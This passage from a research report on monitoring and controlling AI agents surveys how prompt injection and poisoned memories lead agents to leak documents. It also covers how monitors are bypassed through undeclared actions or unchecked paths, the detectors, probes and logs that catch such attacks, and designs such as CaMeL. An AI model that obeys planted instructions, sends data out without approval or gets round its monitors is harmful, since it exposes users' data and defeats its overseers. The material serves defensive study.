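An operator who adds monitoring late can label new data and either delete the old notes or treat them all as untrusted. This can stop an old poisoned note from doing further harm, but the agent also loses useful memories, and an investigator still cannot find out where the deleted notes came from.

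### Actions that bypass the monitor

A monitor can stop only what passes through it. *Kairos* (2026) notes that a monitor placed where an agent sends out its tool calls sees only the actions the agent declares. For example, a coding agent might declare that it is running a project's tests, and the monitor would see only that routine call even if the test program opened a network connection and uploaded a file.

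*AgentBouncer* (2026) addresses this by checking system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to do things such as open files or start other programs. It handles network requests through a separate proxy. Because the check comes before the operating system acts, a forbidden operation never takes effect, and the harmless parts of the same tool call can continue. At this level, though, it is harder to tell what an action is for, since opening a file may be part of a repair or a theft. AgentBouncer therefore uses a language model to judge requests that its fixed rules do not cover, based on the agent's task.

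Planning for complete mediation does not guarantee it. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes tool checks built into an operating system for agents, at first claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system passed through a check. A later count found 59 paths, 43 of them checked, and the author withdrew the claim. The main tool interfaces were fully covered, but an attacker who finds an unchecked path does not need to defeat the checks on the others. Someone who adds a monitor to another developer's agent also has to count the paths, but with less knowledge of the code.

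### A monitor with the agent's own credentials

If an agent and its monitor run under the same administrator's account, an attacker who steers the agent may be able to stop the monitor, change its rules or edit the log. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a clever attacker can undo a computer's stored record of tampering, whereas a thief who breaks open a locked cabinet leaves visible damage. They also recommended mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that a single deception is not enough to defeat them.

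*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar separation to an agent that investigates database faults. The agent writes its own account of each investigation, while three independent programs record its tool traffic, shell commands and file changes. Another program afterwards compares the two records and scores how well they match. If the agent leaves a command out of its account, the comparison can reveal the omission. Gruber and Hilgert suggest a similar check for OpenClaw, where a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript may be a sign of tampering. Investigators have little time to run this check because the runtime logs are often gone after a day.

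Cryptography can partly protect logs from tampering. In a hash-chained log, each entry depends on a short fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An attacker who controls the program that writes the chain could still rebuild it from the altered entry onwards. To prevent this, the operator needs to keep a copy of the log or a signing key somewhere the agent cannot reach.

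This reason supports separating the monitor from the system it watches more than it supports adding the monitor early. An operator can give a monitor its own account and send the logs to another machine at any time. Only the log entries written before the change remain doubtful.

### A baseline learned too late

Some monitors learn what an agent normally does and flag anything unusual. For example, an assistant might normally send about 20 messages a day. In March an attacker compromises it, and it also begins forwarding five invoices a day to an outside address. In April the firm installs a monitor, which spends the month learning that 25 messages a day are normal, including five to that address. The monitor then does not flag the leak, and it might raise an alert when someone stops it.

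The evidence for this argument is thin. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting agent incidents, offers the nearest support. It warns that a compromise planted in small steps may go unrecognised for longer than the six months for which some rules require firms to keep logs. By the time a firm recognises the compromise, it may have deleted its records of how the agent behaved beforehand.

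The need for an early baseline is the weakest of the five reasons for insisting on monitoring from the first day. Before an agent's first real task, its developer can observe only tests, and a detector trained on tests may raise many false alarms when real users arrive. An operator can also build a fairly clean baseline later by running a fresh copy of the agent with an empty memory and trusted files. Monitors with fixed rules need no baseline.

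### What a useful log contains

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record an agent's inputs, its tool calls with their parameters and outcomes, and traces of its reasoning, including plans it rejected. It also recommends that the companies that deploy the agent then protect the logs and set up alerts. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that links a single tool call to its session, the agent's plan, the credential it used and the version of the policy that allowed it.

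The important inputs to record are those that entered the model's context. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording the specific passages retrieved, because a list of all the documents the agent could have opened does little to explain why it acted. A useful log also needs memory reads and writes, the identities of the agent and user, and any approvals or refusals.

To see how much these details matter, suppose that Maria's assistant also saved a note from the hostile email. The technician starts to investigate when the client calls on day 25. In one version, the log contains only the final outputs: the drafts shown to Maria and the messages sent. Its only relevant line gives the time, address and attachment of a message from Maria's account. In the other version, the log contains these entries.

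| Time | Event | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Day 4, 13:59 | Input | Nine emails with their senders; the fourth is from an unfamiliar outside address |
| Day 4, 14:00 | Tool call | A search for the current tender document, with the name and version of the file found |
| Day 4, 14:00 | Tool call | A message to an outside address with the file attached; sent by the assistant with Maria's authority; no approval requested |
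| Day 4, 14:01 | Memory write | A note to send future tender documents to the same address; source: the fourth email |
| Day 18, 10:20 | Memory read | The same note, retrieved during another task; no message followed |

The technician can answer very different questions from the two logs.

| Question | Final outputs only | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| When did the document leave, and where did it go? | Yes | Yes |
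| Did Maria or the assistant send it? | No, because both use her account | Yes, the assistant did |
| What had the assistant read beforehand? | No | Yes, including who sent it |
| Did anyone approve the message? | No | Yes; the assistant asked nobody |
| Could the leak happen again? | No | Yes; the planted note is still in memory |
| Was it an attack or a mistake? | No | Very probably an attack |
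| Why did the model obey the email? | No | Only in part |

With the shorter log, the firm might blame Maria, or delete the email and leave the planted note in place. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) makes the general point that prompt injection and an agent's own harmful errors are hard to tell apart afterwards without a trace of its decisions. The technician does have other evidence, such as the email, if it is still in Maria's inbox, and perhaps the shared drive's access records. With luck and patience, someone could reconstruct much of the attack by hand.

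Even the full log cannot prove why the model acted. Gruber and Hilgert found that some model providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so an investigator cannot read the rest. The technician could rerun the task 20 times with the hostile email and 20 times without it. If the model sends the document out in 15 of the runs with the email and none of the runs without it, the email is almost certainly the cause.

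Neither firm has a monitor that reads the log, so both first hear of the leak from the client on day 25. With the full log, the technician can recognise the attack that afternoon, which ends the detection time, but with the shorter log detection could take weeks longer. Better records therefore speed up the diagnosis but do not by themselves make the first alert come earlier.

### The case for adding controls later

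Nobody can design a control for a threat they have not thought of. A developer who has never heard of hostile instructions in tool descriptions will probably leave them out of both the log and the policy. *Agenra* acknowledges that even a monitor that works perfectly cannot enforce a requirement missing from its rules. In one of its examples, an agent looks up an address in a compromised directory. The monitor correctly follows its rule to trust the directory, and the message goes to the wrong person. Operators will have to add rules as long as attackers find new methods, so a system that cannot accept later additions is badly designed too.

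Some monitors added later can also provide complete mediation. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gateway that runs as a separate process between an agent and its tool server. Every tool call passes through it, and the agent cannot change its rules. An operator could add such a gateway to an existing agent. Nian and colleagues cite another gateway that supports 14 agent frameworks and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. In tests, it blocked all 48 hand-picked attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

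In a 1972 report, Anderson similarly accepted that the Air Force could put a secure query system on an existing machine if the system checked every reference to the database and users had no other way to run programs. Hidden flaws in the underlying software remained a risk.

In each case, coverage is complete only if there is no other path. If Maria's assistant has three tools and reaches all of them through one server, the firm can add a gateway there just as well in the second year as on the first day. But a coding agent that can run any command may contact the outside world without using the gateway. To close that route, the operator has to isolate the agent's network connection and move its credentials into the gateway, which means partly redesigning the system rather than just adding a control. Whether a gateway can be added late therefore depends largely on whether the original developer,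 intentionally or not, gave the agent only one route to the outside world.

Recording everything from the start also has drawbacks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists the conflicts between useful evidence, storage, processing time and the duty to keep no more personal data than necessary, and notes that researchers have not yet studied them in depth. A complete log of Maria's assistant would contain a second copy of much of her correspondence, which might be more convenient for a thief to use than her inbox.

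Careful design can reduce some of this burden. An agent's context grows with each round, so saving all of it every time duplicates the earlier text. If each of ten rounds adds 5,000 tokens, ten complete copies come to 275,000 tokens, whereas saving each addition once takes only 50,000. The log must then record whenever the agent shortened or summarised its context, or nobody can rebuild what the model received. A firm can also protect privacy by storing only a fingerprint of each email. It can later use the fingerprint to prove that a particular message was the one the assistant read, but if the attacker has deleted the message, the firm can't recover its contents from the fingerprint.

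### Do late fixes cost 100 times more?

Advocates of early security often repeat a rule from software engineering that a fault can cost up to 100 times more to fix late than early. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation of the rule they found to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related work. Boehm based the book's cost curve on large 1970s systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies, but the individual data points are not available. A later table cited nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book contained real project data, and some of the others used fictitious examples.

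Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged the time they spent on each task. For faults introduced during design, the median time to fix was 11 minutes at the design review and 13 minutes in system testing, near the end of development. For faults in the requirements, it rose from 13 minutes to 24. The only increase that stood out statistically was for faults introduced in planning, where the median tripled from 8 minutes at the requirements review to 24 in the first tests of the code, still far less than a hundredfold increase.

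The finding has limits. All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, which emphasises careful planning and early reviews, and most projects were small (the median team had six people). The data also cover only the period before delivery. Menzies and colleagues argue that earlier reports showed steep increases even before delivery, so the effect should have appeared in their data if it were universal. They do not claim that it never occurs, and they accept that bad early decisions about a system's architecture may still be too expensive to change.

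The study is good evidence against quoting "100 times" as a law. It is much weaker evidence about the cost of adding a monitor to an agent already in use, because that happens after delivery and may involve the architecture. Workshop participants from IBM and Toshiba reported ratios above 100 for faults found after delivery in large projects, but they provided no data that anyone can check.

The strongest arguments for early monitoring hold even if gaps are easy to fix later. A developer might add an approval field to a log in ten minutes, but the field would still be empty for everything the agent had already done.

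### Which controls can wait

An operator can add a control late if the control only has to affect future actions and the system already has a suitable place for it. This does not hold for controls that depend on information about the past.

| Control | Can an operator add it later? | What a late start leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower or shorter-lived credentials | Yes | Damage already done |
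| Separate account and storage for the monitor | Yes | Tampering with earlier log entries |
| Fixed alert rules | Yes, if the log has the necessary fields | Past events without those fields |
| Gateway for tool calls | Yes, if all actions use one exit | Actions that take another path |
| Complete mediation of an agent that can run any command | Usually only with a partial redesign | Whatever the agent did before the redesign |
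| Learned baseline | Yes, from a clean copy of the agent | Whether earlier behaviour was normal |
| Provenance labels | For new data only | The sources of existing notes |
| Detailed log | For new events only | Everything that nobody recorded |

A developer with little time should therefore start with the last two rows and with a single exit for the agent's actions. In Maria's firm, that would mean recording the source of every email and note from the first day and sending all tool calls through one server. The firm could choose a detector later and replace it when attackers change their methods. A new detector could also search the old records for attacks that nobody knew about at the time.

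## Experiments on delayed attacks and on detectors

Experiments give the clearest measurements of how long a manipulation stays hidden and how often a detector catches it. Experimenters who plant hostile text in a test agent know when it arrived and can record every step the agent takes afterwards, information that victims of real attacks rarely have. However, experimenters measure the delay in turns, sessions and seconds instead of days.

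### Planted memories that wait

Researchers at the University of Calgary simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory and followed each agent over time, instead of recording only whether the attack succeeded. One of them describes the work in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The team studied four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Some attacks were hard to distinguish from normal behaviour for much of an interaction. Backdoor triggers and slow drift in particular could pass evaluations that examined one step at a time, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. The article is a summary for general readers, so it is better evidence that attacks can escape detection this way than of how often they do.

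*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage of a delayed attack on six models. The attacker controlled only a document, such as a news article or a legal filing, that a user gave to an assistant. For the attack to work, the assistant had to store a false memory about the user, retrieve it in a new conversation and act on it. The researchers tested the first stage with 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned conversation, such as a preference for one brand of drinks. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as a wish to upload exported files to a certain address.

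When GPT-5.5 wrote its own memories, it stored the false memory in 99.8% of the 500 conversational tests, the highest rate in the study. When a separate program decided what to remember, the rate was 75.0%, and for the 200 action memories it was 46.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 5.5% of the action memories under the same conditions.

The researchers then placed successfully stored memories among harmless ones and gave each model new tasks without the original document. The action tests ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw. Each model received 100 tasks on the same subject as the false memory and 100 on other subjects. The table gives the results for the related tasks when a separate program managed the memory.

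| Model | Stored the memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% |

The models acted on a retrieved memory in 60% to 89% of these tests, but that range excludes attacks that failed at an earlier step. The study's own end-to-end rates ranged from 3% to 66%, close to the products in the last column. When the new task was unrelated to the memory, the models acted on a retrieved memory in only 6% to 17% of tests, and the end-to-end rate was at most 5%.

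A poisoned memory can therefore have no effect for many tasks, until its subject comes up. If Maria's assistant had stored a false note about tender documents, it might have handled ordinary supplier mail for weeks without any sign of a problem.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that these attacks work on real products, but not how often a typical attack would.

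Storing an instruction and acting on it are separate events that are easy to confuse in a test. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) ran a delayed attack over four sessions on 29 hosted versions of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the first session, the agent searched for company rules to save and found a false one about forwarding email. After two harmless sessions, the user asked in the fourth for a draft of a project update. Seven of the 29 versions sent email to the attacker's address in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs.

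GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the attacker nothing in 40 runs each, but the user had asked only for a draft, and these models sent almost no email to anyone. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 also sent it to the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. A tester who ran only the first experiment could have concluded that GPT-5.4 was safe.

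Leong made sure that the agents found the hostile text. Two of the three files in their document store were hostile, and the user had asked them to save rules. The rates describe what happens after an agent encounters such a file, not how often agents would encounter one at work. The tools were also simulated, and Leong makes no claim about success rates in real deployments.

Some delays come from the memory system itself. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows a poisoned memory from storage to harm and repair, gives the example of a temporary instruction given while a new vendor is being approved. If the memory system drops the date, the instruction looks permanent and causes an error later, unless somebody corrects the stored instruction. The same thing could happen to an honest instruction. Every combination of agent software and model in the benchmark was susceptible to memory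 attacks.

### Counting the delay in turns

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, propose a measure of delay within a single task. If hostile text becomes readable in round t₀ and the agent first departs from its task to serve the attacker in round t₁, the attack latency is

Λ = t₁ − t₀.

To compare tasks of different lengths, they divide the latency Λ by the number of rounds in the attacked run or in a clean run of the same task, whichever is longer. Suppose an agent reads hostile text in round 3 and first serves the attacker in round 7. If the clean run takes eight rounds and the attacked run takes ten, the latency is four rounds, and dividing by ten gives 0.4.

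In Maria's case, the assistant read the email in the first round and searched for the tender document in the second, so the latency was one round. This excludes the three days the email spent in her inbox and the 21 days before the technician recognised the leak. The count stops when the agent deviates, even if nobody ever notices, although Yang and colleagues describe latency as how long a defender stays unaware. In this report's terms, latency covers the last part of the time to deviation, and detection time starts when the agent deviates.

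The measure also depends on judging which step was the first deviation. Maria's assistant might search for the tender document to answer a client's legitimate question, and that search would look the same as one that was a deviation.

To test whether delay helps an attacker, Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the hostile text and the target tool the same, but the agent now took several reasonable steps before deviating. Successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 against one defence, from 4 to 26 against another and from 7 to 16 against a third. The rewritten attacks were also less conspicuous than the originals, so the delay may not explain the whole increase.

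Most attacks in standard tests act much faster. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on simulated banking tasks. Each model faced 576 scenarios, made by combining 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four ways of writing the attack. The attacks hijacked the models in 82% to 100% of scenarios. In 89% to 100% of the hijacked runs, the agent called the attacker's chosen tool in the very next step. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the result still suggests that long delays come mainly from how an attacker writes the text and from stored memory, rather than from the model being slow to act on an attack.

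The information a monitor needs depends on how soon the agent obeys a planted instruction. If the agent obeys in the next step, the monitor has to judge the text or the tool call almost immediately. If several sessions pass first, the monitor has more time to find the planted note in memory.

### Detectors that read incoming text

An operator can use a second language model as a judge that examines outside text before the agent reads it. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with simpler filters and with the paper's own system on four sets of attacks. On AgentDojo, the standard judges caught all 250 attacks and raised no false alarms. On two other benchmarks, they caught 50.0% of 240 attacks and 63.2% of 250.

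SafeClawBench, the benchmark with the 50.0% result, places the hostile request in the user's own prompt. A judge that looks for a third party's instructions inside a document is less likely to flag such a request. The drop therefore reflects a different kind of attack as well as a harder one, but an operator who relied on the AgentDojo score would still have been badly misled.

CAITLYN first applies fixed rules, which take about a hundredth of a second. If no rule matches, it makes two calls to a language model in parallel and blocks the text if either reports an attack. The complete system caught 63.7% and 76.4% of the attacks on the two harder benchmarks and took 2.1 to 2.5 seconds per check. In a separate run to compare its components, it caught 82.1% and 82.0% but took 5.17 seconds on average. The researchers attribute such differences in speed to how busy the servers were. The detection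 rate on SafeClawBench differed by 18 percentage points between the two runs, which is a good reason not to rely on the rate from a single run.

The rules alone raised no false alarms, but they caught only 3.2% of the AgentDojo attacks and at most 48.4% in any test. The complete system made more mistakes on harmless text. In tests with whole agents, it wrongly stopped none of the harmless AgentDojo tasks, but it stopped 12.9% to 19.4% of the harmless conversations in another benchmark, where they closely resembled attacks. Some agents finished sooner with the system because a blocked agent never reaches its later tool calls, so total running time can understate the time a detector adds.

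CAITLYN includes a second component that studies attacks the first one missed and writes new detection rules. The system tests each rule on known attacks and harmless examples before using it. An operator can use CAITLYN to add controls for attacks the original developer did not foresee.

Leong's experiments show how much a detector's position matters. In 5,040 runs on nine open models, filters on the user's request never checked the hostile document, because the agent retrieved it from the company's files. Small detectors at the point of retrieval checked the document but failed to flag it, probably because it looked like an ordinary compliance rule. These detectors included a classifier built from 60 examples and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In a separate test, three leading commercial models did flag the document. An operator may therefore need a more capable detector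 at the point of retrieval, which costs more for every document it checks.

### Traps and lists of approved values

A detector can also watch for actions that no legitimate task requires, instead of examining the incoming text. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) gives an agent three fake tools with obviously malicious names and plants five fake credentials in the agent's environment. It also compares payment accounts, email domains and web addresses with a list of approved values. Because it checks every tool call before the tool runs, it can raise an alert before the first harmful action takes effect. The checks add less than 50 milliseconds.

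In 512 attack runs per model, GPT-4o-mini obeyed 129 attacks, of which the system caught 117, and GPT-5-mini obeyed 125, all of which the system caught. The system raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs (97 tasks, each run five times on GPT-4o-mini).

However, it is unclear which attacks count as obeyed. When Rassul and Rashid compare their system with another defence, they report no successful attacks on GPT-5-mini and a success rate of 10.0% on GPT-4o-mini, or about 51 of 512 runs. The higher counts of 125 and 129 may include attempts that did not achieve the attacker's goal. If so, the detection rates apply to attempts, and the rate for completed attacks could differ.

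The list of approved values raised more alarms than the fake tools used as traps, with 120 against 15 on GPT-4o-mini and 127 against 59 on GPT-5-mini. The list would probably have caught the leak at Maria's firm, because the assistant sent the tender document to an unfamiliar address. The fake tools would have missed it, since the assistant used only its real search and email functions.

This also makes the perfect record on harmless runs hard to generalise. The 97 test tasks use a fixed set of legitimate recipients, while Maria's firm deals with new suppliers and clients. If the firm writes to 30 new domains a week, somebody has to approve each one in advance or the detector raises 30 false alarms. An operator might accept that for payments but soon disable the detector for ordinary mail.

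### Signals inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, at each layer. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, to distinguish the hidden states of hijacked agents from those of agents doing their normal work. They trained it on 80% of the recorded runs, tested it on the rest, and set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 5% of normal runs.

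On the open model Qwen3-14B, the probe caught 53.00% of hijacked runs when it checked the model at the moment of a tool call, and 97.12% when it checked earlier, as a tool's result entered the model and before the model committed to its next call. Checking earlier also raised detection from 67.0% to 98.7% on LLaMA3-8B and from 86.9% to 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. A monitor at this earlier point can stop the agent before it deviates, so there is no delay between deviation and detection.

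These results come from the same banking tasks and attack styles used in training. If the normal runs contained no hostile text, the probe may partly have learned to recognise such text rather than the model's decision to obey it. Such a probe would also flag an agent that read an attack and ignored it. An operator might still want to know about the attack but should not stop every such task. Most firms that use a commercial model through a hosted service cannot see its hidden states, so only the provider could run the probe for them.

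Pulipaka and colleagues also trained probes to recognise documents that plant false memories. With as few as 125 training documents, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hostile item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks at a tolerable false positive rate. Zhu and colleagues' probe for the model GLM4-9B had an AUROC of 0.983 but missed 13% of hijacked runs when it wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones.

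A probe is also specific to its model. When Pulipaka and colleagues applied a probe from one model to another after a basic adjustment, it did little better than chance. When they aligned the two models' internal representations more carefully, the AUROC reached 0.74 to 0.85 for nearly all pairs. A firm that replaces the model in its agent may therefore also have to rebuild the detector.

### Tracing an action to one memory

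An operator who receives an alert knows that something is wrong, but not which of many stored memories caused it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that books flights and retrieves five memories before payment. One memory contains an attacker's payment address but looks routine, while a harmless one looks suspicious. The agent uses the attacker's address, leaks the user's credentials and reports a successful booking.

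To find the memory responsible, DriftGuard returns to a saved point just before the agent acted and continues the run twice, once with all the memories intact and once with the suspected harmful content removed from one of them. The researchers then check whether the action changed, whether the attack and the policy violation disappeared, and whether the agent completed its original task. Because the same model can act differently between runs, they repeat the comparison and take a majority vote on each question. In the flight example, only changing the memory with the payment address prevents the leak.

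These replays take too long to run during normal work. If an agent performs ten actions and retrieves five memories before each, repeating each replay three times requires 150 altered continuations and 30 unaltered ones. Pan and colleagues therefore run the replays in advance and use the results to train a smaller model, which scores each memory before the agent acts. They report that it identifies harmful memories accurately across several agents and types of attack.

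An investigator could use the slower replays after an alert, much as Maria's technician could rerun a task with and without the hostile email. This could speed up the diagnosis. But a faithful replay requires the exact memories, the state of the tools and a saved copy of the environment from before the action. If the developer did not arrange to keep them, an operator who buys the detector later cannot replay the incident this way.

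### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble, but the evidence from hijacked agents is discouraging. Zhu and colleagues searched the reasoning of Qwen2.5-14B for words such as "suspicious" or "should not" and found clear resistance in only 6.2% of its hijacked runs. In about 66%, the agent complied without a sign of hesitation. In another 10.9%, it acknowledged the hostile instruction or presented it as part of the user's task. Across all nine models, the share with clear resistance ranged from 4.5% to 8.8%. These shares may be somewhat too low, because a keyword search can miss doubts expressed in other words.

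The models' next-token probabilities showed greater uncertainty in hijacked runs than in normal runs, even when the written reasoning sounded confident. A monitor with access to these probabilities might detect signs of hijacking that a reader of the text would miss.

The opposite mismatch occurred in another of Leong's experiments, in which three OpenAI models reviewed proposed code changes that contained a hostile instruction. The models often described the instruction as suspicious and carried it out anyway. The measured rate is an upper bound, partly because it counts agents that only opened a file of secrets. This failure is easier for a monitor to handle, because the monitor could raise an alert when the agent expresses suspicion and stop it before its next call.

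Planted memories are harder to find in written reasoning. Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories work best when they resemble useful context, such as the user's preferences or usual procedures. An agent that writes "the user wants exports uploaded to this address" is reporting its memory accurately, so only the source of the memory would reveal the attack.

Adaptive attackers and capable models can defeat some monitors, so a detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks may overstate the share of attacks a monitor would catch in real use.

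### Ten hostile calls in a million

A detector that performs very well in laboratory tests can be almost useless in practice if attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, and ten are hostile. A detector that catches 95% of hostile calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise, on average, 9.5 true alerts and about 10,000 false alerts a day. Only about one alert in 1,050 would be real. Checking them all at one minute each would take 167 hours, or an eight-hour day for 21 people.

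The false positive rate matters much more here than the last few points of detection. This table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| False positive rate | False alerts per day | True alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 5,260 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | About 1 in 2 |

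The early check that raised detection on Qwen3-14B from 53% to 97.12% had a 5% false positive rate. At this company, it would catch 9.7 of the ten hostile calls instead of 5.3, and either version would produce about 50,000 false alerts a day. That is too many to notify a person each time, but an operator could still use the check to trigger a second, more careful one.

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 runs, but Rassul and Rashid calculate that the true rate could be as high as 0.79%. If that rate applied to each call, a million calls a day would produce 7,900 false alerts. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 varied runs without a false alarm.

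If CAITLYN took 2.1 to 2.5 seconds for each of a million checks a day, an average of 24 to 29 checks would be running at any moment. A large company could afford that, but a task with ten calls would take 21 to 25 seconds longer if the agent had to wait for each check.

The figure of ten hostile calls is invented, and real rates vary widely between firms. An agent that reads mail from the public is a more likely target than one that sorts internal files. An operator can reduce false alerts by checking only risky calls. If 10,000 of the million calls send data outside the company and all ten hostile ones are among them, a false positive rate of 1% produces 100 false alerts instead of 10,000. But the hostile call that matters may be a memory write, which this narrower monitor would miss.

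### Steps that pass unseen

A long attack gives a monitor several chances. If it catches each visible step with probability q, and the chances are independent, the probability that k steps all pass unseen is

(1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 0.2, the probability that three steps pass undetected is 0.8³, or about 51%. For ten steps, it is about 11%. If the attack continues long enough, the monitor detects it at the fifth step on average, but the earlier steps may already have done the damage by then.

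The chances of detecting an attack at each step are often not independent, because a monitor that misses one step will probably miss the next. If a monitor always recognises one attack in five and never recognises the rest, it catches 20% of attacks at the first step but misses the other 80%, whether they take three steps or thirty. Repeated checks help most when they use different evidence, such as when one monitor checks incoming text and another checks outgoing files.

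The formula covers only steps at which the attack is visible. After an attacker plants a false memory, the agent may complete a hundred normal tasks before retrieving it. Checking those tasks does not increase the chance of detection unless the monitor also inspects the agent's stored notes.

### From turns to days

The same number of steps can take very different lengths of time. Three steps in one task may take less than a minute, while three steps in weekly sessions take at least two weeks. The calculation above gives 51% for both, but the second case leaves the operator far more time to find the planted note in some other way. In Leong's experiment, two harmless sessions separated the hostile document from the email request, but all four sessions could run back to back. In a company, the same sequence could take an afternoon or a year.

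CAITLYN takes 2.1 to 2.5 seconds to examine one piece of text. This cannot be compared with the median of 14 days that Mandiant reports for detecting intruders in 2025, which includes all the time when nobody was looking in the right place. At Maria's firm, the mail filter raised an alert after an hour, but people took another 21 days to recognize the attack because the technician dismissed the alert. The experiments on detectors count an alert as a success as soon as a program raises it, so they leave out the time people take to recognize an attack after the alert, which was the longest delay in her case.

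Success rates do not carry over directly either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* grades its evidence by whether it comes from a controlled demonstration, an observation on a real product, a confirmed incident or speculation. It does not combine success rates from separate experiments into a probability for a whole attack. Multiplying the rate at which a model stores a false memory in one test by the rate at which a model obeys an instruction in another means little if the agents, tasks and attackers differ. Multiplying the success rates of the stages in Pulipaka and colleagues' study is more reasonable, because the models and the type of attack are the same throughout and the result can be checked against the study's end-to-end tests.

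Researchers can still use experiments to rank designs under the same conditions and to find detectors that fail on unfamiliar attacks. To measure detection time in days, they would have to plant a harmless test compromise in a working organisation without telling the staff who handle alerts, and record when somebody recognised it.

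## Experiments on restrictions built into the agent's design

A detector helps only if it detects the attack. A developer can also design an agent so that outside text cannot determine which actions it takes. An attack can then fail even if nobody detects it. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one such design, CaMeL, in 2025.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test, which divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL in every agent. A new version that also protects messages between agents stopped every attack.

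The averages combine very different results for each model. Attacks on unprotected agents succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had few successful attacks to prevent on the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in large tests. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL, so the study was not an independent replication.

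### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL by checking a plan before it runs, describes how these three components work together.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It sees no outside data.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result as a variable, with tags that record where the data came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the contents.
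3. If the plan requires somebody to read outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer as another tagged variable.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, which allows or denies the call.

The first three steps prevent outside text from adding a tool call to the plan. The fourth covers planned calls that contain data an attacker has influenced.

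From Maria's request for draft replies to the week's supplier mail, the planning model might write this program:

```
for email in read_mail(folder="suppliers", since="Monday"):
    reply = quarantined_model("Draft a reply", email)
    save_draft(to=email.sender, text=reply)
```

The hostile paragraph in the email reaches only the quarantined model, where it can ruin one draft. It cannot change the program, which never searches the shared drive or sends anything, so the tender document stays where it is.

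Suppose Maria had instead asked the assistant to send suppliers any documents they requested. The plan would include a search and a message, and the hostile email could influence both the search terms and the address, so separating the plan from the data would not stop the leak. But if the tender document's tag listed only the firm's staff as readers, a policy against sending documents to anyone else would block the call. The same policy would allow the call if somebody had marked the whole folder as public.

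The interpreter denies the call before the harmful action, whereas the filter at Maria's firm raised its alert an hour afterwards. If the interpreter also logs the call and its tags, the technician can see which email the address came from.

### When one protected agent instructs another

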